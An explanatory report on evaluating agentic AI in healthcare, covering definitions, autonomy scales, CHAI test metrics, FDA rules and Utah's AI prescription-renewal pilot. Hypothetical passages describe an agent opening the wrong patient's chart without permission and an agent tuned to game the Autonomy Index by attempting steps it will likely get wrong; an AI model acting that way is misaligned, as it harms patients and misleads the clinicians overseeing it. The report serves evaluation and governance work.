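# Evaluating Agentic AI Systems in Healthcare: Autonomy, Monitoring, Connected Data Systems and Error Correction

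## What makes a clinical AI system agentic

An agentic AI system, or agent, is software that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its actions and adapting them to what it observes. In healthcare, agents can search a patient's record, draft or place orders, call patients and hand cases to staff. Most clinicians first encountered AI as prompted tools, which produce output only when a person asks for it and leave every action to that person.

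The difference matters most when the system makes a mistake. A clinician has a chance to catch a prompted tool's mistake before it reaches a patient, but an agent with permission to write orders can enter its mistake directly into the record and base its next step on it.

### The parts of an agent

Developers build most current agents around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model can only write text and has no access to this morning's blood results. Tool calls connect it to other systems. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software runs the request, and the result comes back to the model as more text. One call might search for a lab result, and the next might create an order.

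In a hospital, an agent uses its tools mostly to access the electronic health record (EHR), the software that hospitals and practices use to store patient data and enter orders. EHR vendors store data differently, so the agent's calls often go through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for exchanging health records and orders. FHIR divides a record into typed units, such as an Observation for a lab result or a MedicationRequest for a prescription. To fetch a patient's recent potassium values, an agent requests the Observations that match the patient's identifier, the code for potassium and a start date. To order a repeat test, it creates a ServiceRequest. A hospital can let an agent read records without giving it permission to write to them.

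A model with tools becomes an agent when it works in a loop. It observes the current state of the case, plans by breaking the goal into steps, acts by making a tool call, checks the result and repeats. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes designs of this kind, which alternate planning with tool calls so that the system can revise its later steps after each observation. An agent's trace is the stored record of everything it read, decided, called and wrote in one task.

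### One potassium result, three systems

In an invented case, a 71-year-old man with chronic kidney disease is asleep on a surgical ward, one of four that a single doctor is covering. At 02:10 the laboratory files a potassium result of 6.4 mmol/L. The upper limit of normal is around 5.0, and a value this high can disturb the heart's rhythm. His chart includes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that raises potassium, and potassium tablets that somebody started three days ago and forgot to stop. The result could also be falsely high, because blood cells sometimes burst in the sample tube and leak potassium.

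With a prompted tool, nothing happens at 02:10, and the result stays in the EHR until someone opens it. Suppose the doctor opens it at 03:00 and asks a chatbot for advice, pasting in the potassium value and some of the drug list. The chatbot sensibly suggests repeating the sample, recording an electrocardiogram (ECG) and reviewing the drugs. The doctor started the work, chose which data to give the tool, and carries out every action herself. If she left the potassium tablets out of the list, the answer will not mention them.

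A fixed-rule alert responds sooner. Software compares every new potassium result with a threshold of, say, 6.0 and pages the doctor at 02:11. The result itself is the trigger, meaning the event that starts the system's work. But the software checks only that number, so it sends the same page for a patient whose potassium has been 6.1 for a year and for a sample that the laboratory has already marked as damaged. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026), a review of agents for kidney care, blames this failure to consider context for part of the alert fatigue that makes clinicians ignore such messages. The doctor still has to read the chart and act on it.

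The agent starts from the same trigger but does more. It fetches the earlier values (4.9 on admission, 5.4 yesterday), the kidney function, the drug chart and the laboratory's comment on sample quality. The values are rising and the sample looks sound, so it plans a repeat test, an ECG and a pause in the tablets. Its next step depends on its permissions. It may only draft the three orders and page the doctor to sign them. Or the hospital may let it order the repeat test and the ECG itself, as delegated actions (actions that no person approves first), while the pause in the tablets still needs the doctor's approval. At 02:50 the repeat value comes back at 6.6, and the agent escalates the case by handing it to the doctor as urgent. If the repeat had been 4.8, the agent would have dropped the plan and filed a note.

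| | Prompted tool | Fixed-rule alert | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | The doctor's question | The new result | The new result |
| Who gathers the data | The doctor | The software reads one value, the doctor reads the rest | The agent, through tool calls |
| Who chooses the next step | The doctor | The doctor | The agent, within its permissions |
| Who acts | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor, or the agent for delegated actions |

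The clearest sign that the third system is an agent comes at 02:50, when a second result changes what it does. Its early start doesn't make it an agent, since the alert starts just as early, and the doctor could also have launched the agent herself by asking it to sort out the potassium in bed 12.

### Strict and loose definitions

In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of predictive, generative and agentic systems, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) call a system agentic when it pursues an explicit goal through repeated interaction with its environment. The system must plan towards the goal, keep context or memory between steps, select its tools or actions, evaluate the results and adapt what it does next. Using several agents, external tools or a multi-step pipeline is not enough. For example, a pipeline that always fetches the chart, summarises it and then drafts a letter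 is not agentic under this definition, even if it runs three models in a row, because nothing it finds in the chart changes the sequence. Baydili and colleagues judge the degree of autonomy separately, by how much control people keep.

Other reviewers define agents differently. Ardic (2026) keeps planning, tool use and adaptation as criteria but does not require memory, and treats human oversight as a safeguard around the system rather than one of its capabilities. Thongprayoon and colleagues are stricter, requiring a clinical agent to perceive patient data continuously and learn from feedback. By that standard, the potassium agent might not count as an agent on nights when a doctor has to launch it, which seems odd because the software is the same. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, a scoping review, is vaguer, describing agents by their semi-autonomy, context awareness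 and adaptive learning, terms that would also cover many ordinary decision aids.

People who build and use these systems use the word even more loosely. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford study of 20 people in the United States, each interviewed by video for 45 to 60 minutes between August and December 2025. They were developers who design or test such systems, implementers who fit them into clinical work, and end users such as a nurse practitioner. The team used grounded theory, in which researchers derive their categories from the transcripts instead of testing a preset hypothesis.

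The interviewees did not share a definition of "agentic". Developers tended to describe planning, breaking a problem into subtasks, memory and tool use, which is close to the strict definition. Clinical users and implementers meant something more modest, which one doctoral student summed up as "automating a workflow with concrete steps". A startup's chief executive preferred a spectrum, with passive listening tools at the lower end. A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword" that the field keeps redefining to cover whatever last year's models could not do. One physician had heard it used both for systems that act in the world and for collections of algorithms that work as a team. Baydili and colleagues explicitly rule out the second use. Another interviewee would not apply the word to most deployed systems, because they do only one task.

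The interviews covered twenty people, some recruited through earlier interviewees, so they cannot show how common each view is. They do show that a hospital and a vendor can sign a contract for an "agentic" product while picturing different products. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues add that if nobody agrees on what the system is, each party can hold someone else responsible when it fails.

### Watching and acting are separate properties

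A buyer should ask separately whether a clinical AI system monitors without being asked and whether it acts without approval. Much of the confusion about what makes a system agentic comes from treating these as one question.

Monitoring and autonomy are separate properties. A fixed-rule alert can check every potassium result in a hospital, day and night, without placing any orders. AI Consult, which clinics in Kenya use to check a clinician's entries during a visit, also leaves the decisions to the clinician. Doctronic's prescription service in Utah acts only when a patient asks for a renewal, but its design allows it to grant one without a doctor approving that case first.

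People in the field still tend to treat the two as one step. The startup chief executive in the Stanford study warned against switching from a reactive system to a proactive one without human oversight in high-risk areas. The caution is sensible, but a proactive system that only pages people carries a different risk from one that writes orders. Most interviewees also reported that, as of late 2025, no deployed clinical system worked without human oversight, though the Utah programme has since complicated that account.

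Watching and acting need different measurements. To measure watching, the evaluator records how many dangerous potassium results the system caught, how late it caught them, and how many needless pages it sent per night. To measure acting, the evaluator counts how many of the orders the system placed without approval were wrong, and how many someone reversed before they reached the patient. A good score on one is not evidence of a good score on the other. The next section covers scales of autonomy, which grade only the permission to act.

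### How often the label fits

Nursing is the field where reviewers have checked the label against behaviour most carefully. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, searched five databases up to 10 September 2026 and kept 28 reports, 23 of them published in 2026. Instead of trusting the authors' vocabulary, they looked for evidence of three features:

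- The system carries out a goal-directed sequence of more than one action.
- Information that arrives while it runs changes a later action, route, tool or plan. A change in the wording of a reply does not count.
- Depending on what it finds, it uses an outside tool or information source, changes something in its environment, or hands the case over. A lookup that runs for every case does not count.

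Thirteen of the 28 reports (46%) met all three criteria. Eleven lacked at least one, and four gave too little detail to tell. The potassium alert would fail the first criterion because it performs a single action.

These criteria are looser than the strict definition in that fixed rules can satisfy them, provided the branch taken depends on what happens at runtime. A telephone script that transfers worrying calls to a nurse may therefore qualify, even without a model that plans. El Arab and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the scheme, that they did not calculate how often the two coders agreed before discussion, and that a different ruling on one robotics report would reduce the count from 13 to 12.

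Only two of the 13 evaluated live work between nurses and AI. Four describe robots tested without nurses or patients, three evaluate clinical systems offline, two concern education and two concern patient information.

One of these was a randomised trial at an outpatient reception, with 2,164 patients in the analysis. An audio chatbot talked with patients, and a nurse stepped in when the system detected its own uncertainty. Mean satisfaction was 3.91, compared with 3.39 for nurses alone. The uncertainty check caught 34 of the 40 replies (85%) that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. El Arab and colleagues advise caution about comparing the two arms because the same nurses rotated between them every four hours, and the analysis does not seem to have accounted for this.

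The other study examined 1,606 telephone calls to 1,431 patients before medical procedures. The system gave approved instructions, collected answers, redialled when nobody picked up and passed certain concerns to nurses. It could not give medication advice, and a registered nurse had to review and sign off every call. Nursing time was an estimated 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with the 20 minutes that nurses reported for usual care, but the study had no concurrent usual-care group.

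Two further reports covered patient-facing clinical work, one on taking a history of dizziness and one on preparing patients for a specialist consultation, but neither system met the criteria for an agent. So a system can be useful enough to test on real patients without being an agent, and most of the systems that do count as agents here have not yet been tested on real patients. El Arab and colleagues found that none of the 28 reports evaluated who is accountable for an AI-related error or what redress a patient gets.

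### From the answer to the path

A prompted tool can be graded by asking it a question and marking the answer. For an agent, this method misses mistakes made before the final answer. Suppose the potassium agent opens the wrong patient's drug chart. By chance, that patient also takes lisinopril and potassium tablets, so the advice to pause the tablets is still right. A grader who sees only the final recommendation would give the agent full marks, even though it breached one patient's privacy and based its advice for another on the wrong record.

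Baydili and colleagues argue for evaluating the whole path, because an agent can take dangerous steps and still arrive at a plausible answer, and if it starts with the wrong patient or the wrong data, every later step inherits the mistake. They name seven transitions to test in a diagnostic workflow: data retrieval, patient identification, problem representation, generation of possible diagnoses, test selection, interpretation and escalation. If a hypothetical agent gets each transition right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it completes all seven without error in 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87 of cases. About one case in eight therefore contains an error, despite the high accuracy of each step.

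In practice, agents' errors are not independent, and chaining agents can make them worse. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems assembled from individually strong agents. The agents rarely invented facts when tested alone, but did so at rates approaching 14% in a pipeline, because later agents filled the gaps left by earlier mistakes.

Final scores also don't show how serious a failure was. The same team points to a benchmark for web agents that gives a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. On a ward, the equivalent would be giving the same score to an agent that hands the potassium case to the doctor unfinished and one that orders more potassium.

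An evaluator therefore needs a trace of the system's steps as well as the outcome. Baydili and colleagues would check the tool calls, recovery from errors, respect for constraints, and whether the system stops or escalates when it should. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, would also check how many resources the agent uses, since it could reach the right diagnosis by ordering every available test.

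### The CHAI testing framework

The most detailed attempt to turn these demands into metrics for healthcare comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which Orr-Ewing (2025), its director of strategy and policy, describes as an industry-led public-private partnership. CHAI (2026) released a voluntary best practice guide and a voluntary testing framework for agentic AI on 29 July. CHAI has no regulatory authority, and the US health department has said that it does not support the group, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* lists eight leads for the agentic project. Seven work for health software companies or publishers and one is at Duke, so the people setting the tests are, to a fair extent, from the same industry as those whose systems will be tested.

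CHAI's *Agentic AI* covers tool-using agents, agents with memory, agents connected to the EHR and systems that coordinate several agents. It excludes static predictive models, one-shot summaries and chatbots that do not act on other systems. It also addresses a difficulty with grading agents on the path they take, since more than one path can be good. For example, ordering the ECG before the repeat potassium is as acceptable as the reverse. Evaluators should therefore compare an agent's plan with expert review or a set of acceptable plans rather than a single correct path.

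CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* contains 63 metric entries, including one duplicate: 36 on safety and reliability, 22 on usefulness, four on fairness and one on cost. Policy-compliant task completion, for example, measures how often an agent reaches the right outcome without breaking any rules along the way. If the potassium agent reached the right outcome in 90 of 100 test cases but opened a chart without permission in 12 of those 90, its score would be 78%.

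The framework mostly lacks thresholds for acceptable performance. For 52 of the 63 entries, CHAI notes that the cited literature offers no threshold or usable benchmark. Nine more give only the results of particular studies. The other two set numerical limits, one of 0.05 on a measure of unfairness between groups and one of $0.228 per successful task, which applies only in settings like that of the original study. Neither is a limit on clinical harm. Some entries mention a plausible cut-off but reject it, such as 99.9% uptime for telephone agents, which the cited studies do not support. Other cut-offs come from fields far from healthcare, including one for detecting missing protective equipment on building sites.

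CHAI presents its benchmark values as reference points and tells organisations to set thresholds against a local baseline. This is more honest than inventing cut-offs, and a sensible tolerance for error does differ between a scheduling line and a kidney ward. However, two hospitals can both follow the framework and approve agents of very different quality. CHAI's own *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* describes real-world outcome data as scarce. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reported on 2 December that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, regards proving that the tools work as the industry's biggest obstacle.

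### What evaluations measure now

One of CHAI's metrics is whether an evaluation covers enough kinds of evidence. It is based on a review of agent evaluations in medicine and other fields, *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, by Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025). The review team overlaps heavily with the team that conducted the Stanford interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent. The reviewers screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025, kept 84, and recorded which kinds of metric each one used.

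| Kind of measurement | Share of the 84 papers |
|---|---|
| Technical (task success, accuracy, speed) | 83% |
| Safety and governance | 53% |
| Human-centred (trust, usability, fit with work) | 30% |
| Economic | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred | 15% |
| Any follow-up over time | 5% |

Only 15% of papers measured both technical performance and human factors. Since 83% measured technical performance and 30% measured human factors, the overlap had to be at least 13% (83 + 30 − 100), and it would have been about 25% if the two choices were unrelated. The literature has therefore nearly split into papers that measure technical performance and papers that measure human factors.

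The breakdown by academic and industry papers is less reliable. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry ones, but 83% overall, which is impossible unless some papers belong to neither group. They also coded each type of metric as yes or no, so a single line about usability counted as much as a year of observation. Neither problem does much to change the finding that only 5% of the 84 papers, or about four, followed an agent over time. A hospital that buys a potassium agent will want to know how it behaves in its sixth month, after the laboratory has changed its codes and the night staff have stopped double-checking it.

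## Levels of autonomy and who authorises an action

People who discuss an agent's autonomy often confuse what the system can do, what it is allowed to do without asking, and how much harm a mistake would cause. The potassium agent might write a flawless ECG order every time, yet the hospital can still require a doctor to sign it. The hospital might also let it order both blood tests and drugs without approval, although a mistake with a drug will usually harm the patient more. A developer can test the system's ability before it is used on a ward. The hospital sets its permissions and can change them in an afternoon without changing the model. The potential harm depends mostly on the action and the patient.

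A single label such as "semi-autonomous" hides these differences. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots that work alongside clinical staff, recommends reporting four dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves high-risk actions and remains accountable. This is thorough, but a hospital committee with twenty agents to approve will probably want something quicker, such as a scale that grades only permission.

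### The A0 to A4 scale

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research on 24 November, sets out such a scale. The scale's five levels are shown here with invented examples from the potassium case.

| Level | Name | The potassium case at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system shows the potassium values, kidney function and drug list on one screen |
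| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests a repeat test, an ECG and a pause in the tablets |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the three orders, and the doctor approves each one before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It orders the repeat test and the ECG itself, within limits that the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's potassium over several days and changes the treatment as the results change |

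One of the two boundaries that matter most, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2. Below it, the doctor has to write the order. Above it, an executable order already exists, and Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation for that specific case before anyone releases it. This boundary matters even though a person still decides at A2, because a doctor who writes an order from scratch has to choose the patient, the drug and the dose, while a prepared order already contains all three, and one click can put a wrong order in the record.

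The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 upward, the system acts without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. A committee may have approved the protocol in advance, much as hospitals let nurses act under standing orders, but it approved a type of action without considering the individual patient. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition at the same point, with the move from advice to delegated execution occurring at Level 3 of its L0 to L5 scale.

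Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and action within a particular hospital workflow, so a product as a whole has no level. The potassium agent could be at A3 for ordering the repeat test, A2 for pausing the tablets and A1 for anything involving dialysis. A vendor who advertises "an A3 agent" has therefore not specified the task, action or workflow to which the level applies. The level depends only on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the individual case. Three other properties describe the set-up but do not determine the level: how much the system influences the decision, how far its actions reach in time, and how far its scope can adapt.

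Liu and Liu propose two documents. An automation scope of practice records what the system may do and under what conditions. An autonomy safety case links that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and states the remaining risks. For the potassium agent, the scope of practice might allow one repeat test per patient per night on four named wards, provided the laboratory feed is working. If the feed fails, the hospital withdraws the permission and the agent goes back to paging the doctor.

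The scale comes from a viewpoint article, and its worked cases illustrate the reasoning but do not show that delegation is safe. Nobody has yet established whether two hospitals would assign the same level to the same workflow, and Liu and Liu leave that test to independent evaluators. They also present higher levels as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks.

Some commercial products are already close to the boundaries between levels. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, describes an Epic tool that queries clinical data and pre-fills order sets, which would be A2 if a clinician then confirms each order. It also describes inbox tools that, in some configurations, send replies to patients. These tools are A3 if nobody approves the replies first. A third example, software that submits prior authorisation requests to insurers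 "without manual triggering", can't be assigned a level because the description covers who starts the work but not who approves it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent drafts 40 repeat blood tests overnight, and in the morning the doctor selects them all and signs once. In practice this workflow runs at A3, although the vendor would call it A2 because every order carries a doctor's signature. The signature is explicit, but if she spent one minute on the batch, she had 1.5 seconds per order, which is too short to open a chart. Her authorisation was therefore neither informed nor specific to each case.

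The answer changes if she read each order first and used the bulk signature only to save clicks. The final screen looks the same either way, so an evaluator has to check the audit log to see which orders she opened and for how long. Whether careful reading catches the errors is a separate question with its own evidence. The same software can therefore shift from A2 to A3 on a busy day. A hospital that wants to stay at A2 could configure the EHR to reject signatures on orders that nobody has opened.

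In the next case, the agent writes a message telling a discharged patient to stop his potassium tablets, and the system sends it after an hour unless a nurse objects. This is A3, because silence is not explicit authorisation. Although a nurse has the chance to stop the message, the system would send it even if every nurse on the unit were busy with a cardiac arrest.

The objection window still reduces harm. If nurses open 70% of the messages within the hour and recognise 80% of the dangerous ones they open, they stop 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of dangerous messages. If they open only 10% at night, they stop 8%. The window is a safeguard around a delegated action, and its value depends on staffing. If the hospital reverses the default, so that the message lapses after an hour unless a nurse reads and approves it, the same software becomes A2.

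The last case is an agent that only reschedules appointments. Although this work seems clerical, the agent changes bookings without approval, so it is at A3, the same level as the agent that orders blood tests on its own. Most rescheduling does little harm, such as moving a routine eye test from Tuesday to Thursday. But delaying a blood test by three weeks could be dangerous for a patient who has just started a drug that raises potassium. The hospital can leave routine moves at A3 and require a clerk or nurse to approve changes to visits that a clinician has marked as time-critical.

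### Why harm needs its own axis

The autonomy scale is not enough on its own, because a higher level does not always bring more danger. An A1 tool that suggests the wrong chemotherapy dose to a hurried doctor can contribute to a death, while an A3 agent that reschedules eye tests will mostly cause annoyance. A hospital that set its safeguards by autonomy level alone would test the scheduling agent more heavily than the chemotherapy tool.

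*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review of how trial sites should govern AI, also separates autonomy from impact. It compares two tools with equal autonomy, one that writes an internal administrative summary and one that explains consent to people deciding whether to join a trial. The review bases the strictness of governance on both autonomy and impact, and generally advises against fully autonomous action on critical tasks.

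The harm an action can cause depends on its severity and on whether anyone can undo it in time. Baydili and colleagues want human review to come before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and warn against adding it as a nominal check at the end. A professor of medicine in the Stanford interviews said that an error rate tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct the course, may be unacceptable in an emergency room.

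Risk also depends on volume. The startup chief executive whom Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed worried about AI that writes patient histories straight into the permanent record, because "with a large enough N" the mistakes would severely affect lives. If an agent writes 200,000 such entries a year and makes a dangerous error, such as omitting a penicillin allergy, in one of every 10,000, then 20 patients a year will have a dangerous error in their records. A reviewer who rated the risk of a single entry would probably let the agent write it alone, because each entry looks like paperwork.

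For kidney care, Thongprayoon and colleagues use risk to sort actions into those an agent may carry out automatically, those a clinician must confirm, and those the agent must escalate. Their examples of automatic tasks include monitoring laboratory values, spotting missing tests and organising a patient's data over time. These are sensible choices, but they involve less autonomy than the word "automatic" suggests. Monitoring and organising data do not change the patient's care, so most of these tasks would count as A0 on the A0 to A4 scale.

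### The Autonomy Index

A level describes permission. To measure how much of the work an agent can do alone, CHAI includes an Autonomy Index in its testing framework. Experts first define the reference steps of a task. The index is then

Autonomy Index = reference steps completed independently and correctly ÷ all reference steps

An agent that correctly completes seven of ten steps without help scores 0.70. CHAI sets no threshold for this index either, and recommends reporting it separately for each type of task, model architecture and autonomy level.

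An agent can score higher than another and be less safe. For example, two hypothetical agents might each work through 100 simulated potassium cases with ten reference steps per case, or 1,000 steps per agent.

| | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed correctly alone | 700 | 900 |
| Steps handed to staff | 290 | 40 |
| Steps done wrongly alone | 10 | 60 |
| Autonomy Index | 0.70 | 0.90 |
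| Share of unaided steps that were wrong | 1.4% | 6.3% |

The bold agent scores higher on the index but makes six times as many unsupervised mistakes. The index treats these mistakes the same as handovers, because a step that the agent gets wrong and a step that it hands to a nurse both add zero to the numerator. If an agent has probability *p* of getting a step right, attempting it adds *p* to the numerator on average. A developer who tuned an agent for the index alone would therefore have it attempt every step, even those it has only a one-in-three chance of getting right.

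An evaluator could remove that incentive with a penalty. If each wrong step loses *c* points, trying raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *c*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 9, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A penalty of 99, which might suit a drug order, raises that threshold to 99%. The size of the penalty therefore represents the harm axis, and somebody has to choose it. CHAI avoids the choice by asking evaluators to report unsafe, rule-breaking and incorrect autonomous steps separately from the index. This is reasonable as long as buyers read both figures.

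The index also depends on decisions unrelated to the model. A well-timed handover to the doctor counts as a success if the experts included it in the reference plan, but lowers the score if they left it out. The agent's permissions also limit its score. If three of the ten steps involve releasing an order and the hospital runs the agent at A2, a doctor has to release those orders, so the agent cannot score above 0.70 however good it is. When two hospitals compare scores without comparing permissions, the difference may reflect only their settings.

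### The legal line between advice and a device

In the United States, the legal status of clinical software turns on whether it is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the definition of a device. The agency's current reading of that law is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it revised on 6 January. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it replaces the version of 2022. Decision support software escapes the device definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

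- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostic devices (which test samples such as blood), or patterns or signals from a signal acquisition system.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
- Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give that professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

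The third criterion separates support from control. According to the training organisation CITI Program, the FDA allows software to inform or influence a professional's judgement but not to replace or direct it. Guideline-based order sets, drug interaction alerts and prioritised lists of treatment options typically meet this criterion.

The 2026 revision relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase the FDA does not define. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* adds that single-recommendation software still fails the third criterion, but the agency is choosing not to regulate it. Vendors of such software therefore depend on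 an agency policy, which is easier to change than the statute.

The guidance does not use the A0 to A4 scale, so applying it to the potassium agent takes some inference. At A1, the agent shows several suggestions and the underlying values, so it probably counts as advice, assuming the FDA treats a reported potassium value as medical information rather than a signal. At A3, the agent orders the repeat test itself and gives a professional no recommendation to review, so on a plain reading it fails the third and fourth criteria. The message telling a patient to stop his tablets also seems to fall outside the exemption, because its recipient is not a health professional.

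A2 is less clear. Drafted order sets resemble the FDA's own examples, and the fourth criterion concerns the software's purpose, so a product that displays its reasons might qualify even on a ward where doctors sign 40 orders in a minute. A workflow can therefore count legally as advice even though Liu and Liu would have grounds to call it delegated action. The rescheduling agent could even run at A3 and still not be a device, because the Cures Act separately excludes software for administrative support, including appointment schedules.

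### Who should grant authority, and when

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, published a governance framework for clinical agents on 13 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article in a publication run by Azra Bihorac, quotes the framework's central principle: "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." Vaidya's *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that four questions accompany the principle. They cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

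The AMA's October principle allows an agent to be given authority, at least on paper, if the evidence is good enough. This is a more open position than the association's public tone might suggest. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported that in August the AMA was insisting that humans remain in the loop and doctors stay central to care. The amount of evidence required is harder to settle. The AMA has a policy of working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluating and validating AI decision support, but CHAI's framework shows how few accepted thresholds exist. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* finds that research is still concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings, which mostly test ability.

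Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that companies market agents as capable of autonomous action, while hospitals run them under near-total human oversight. One doctoral student described current systems as "0% autonomous", and an imaging researcher said, "we don't like autonomy here." Interviewees thought agents worked best in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation, where the stakes are lower. This gap between marketing and use is believable, and it matters to a buyer who pays for A3 and receives A2. The team also writes that autonomy in deployment is decreasing as the marketing grows, but a single round of interviews cannot show a trend. The inbox tools that can send replies to patients suggest that at least some configurations already exceed A2.

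Mandatory sign-off can remove much of the benefit of using an agent, but how much depends on the task. One of the Stanford interviewees thought verification was probably a bigger bottleneck than generation, and the research team concludes that relying on human judgement as a safety backstop limits how far these systems can scale. The share of a clinician's time that an agent saves under sign-off is 1 minus the ratio of checking time to the time the task takes by hand. Another interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cut the work from fifteen minutes per patient to five, a saving of two thirds, with the clinician still reviewing the result. A repeat potassium order that takes 60 seconds to write and 45 seconds to check properly saves only a quarter.

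For urgent actions, the larger problem is delay. If the doctor is in theatre until 03:00, an ECG order that the agent drafts at 02:11 waits 49 minutes for a signature. The argument for delegation is therefore strongest for actions that are urgent or quick to do by hand, and that do little harm when they are wrong. The repeat test and the ECG fit that description, but pausing a drug fits it less well. In June, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) listed unclear autonomy thresholds and escalation rules as a governance gap in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, five months before two of them published the A0 to A4 scale.

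The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would go much further than delegating blood tests. Version 2.1 of its model bill for state legislatures, posted on 25 September 2026, would license companies to provide care through AI, including systems that diagnose and prescribe "without the necessity of human supervision or intervention for each distinct case". Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed. Nonalgorithmic points out that the bill would license the AI as a provider, whereas the AMA would license a function of an AI system. Licensing a function fits a scale that rates one task and action at a time, while licensing the AI as a provider resembles giving the whole product a single level, with the problems that brings.

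The two also differ on when the evidence is due. Under the bill, a state has 90 days to decide on an application, after which the company automatically receives a two-year provisional licence on its own sworn attestation. The company gets a full licence once the system's performance matches that of a reasonably prudent human provider. Much of the proof would therefore come from patients the system is already treating. Supporters could fairly answer that no simulation reproduces real practice, and that requiring complete proof in advance would keep every agent at A2 forever.

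Supervised use partly solves this problem. While an agent works at A2, the hospital can log every order it prepares and every change the doctor makes, which provides evidence of how well the agent performs before the hospital delegates any action to it. Utah designed its prescription renewal programme to move from supervised to unsupervised action in roughly this way. However, the evidence is only reliable if doctors review the orders carefully. If a doctor signs 40 orders in a minute, the log will show no changes, and the agent will appear accurate whether or not the orders were right.

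## Moving from supervised to unsupervised action: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI system that could eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that runs a health chatbot. The system began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents in December 2025 (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). The pilot starts at A2 on the A0 to A4 scale, and the state's plan would move it to A3.

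### What the state agreed to

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can waive particular rules for companies testing AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either party can end it at any time.

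Utah promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful practice when the AI authorises a renewal. It also won't discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The company is exempt from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Anyone harmed can still sue, and federal law still applies. Doctronic's executives would not say in an interview whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

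The agreement lists 192 medicines in nine groups, from blood pressure drugs and antidepressants to contraceptives, eye drops and vitamins. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which both need blood tests to be used safely.

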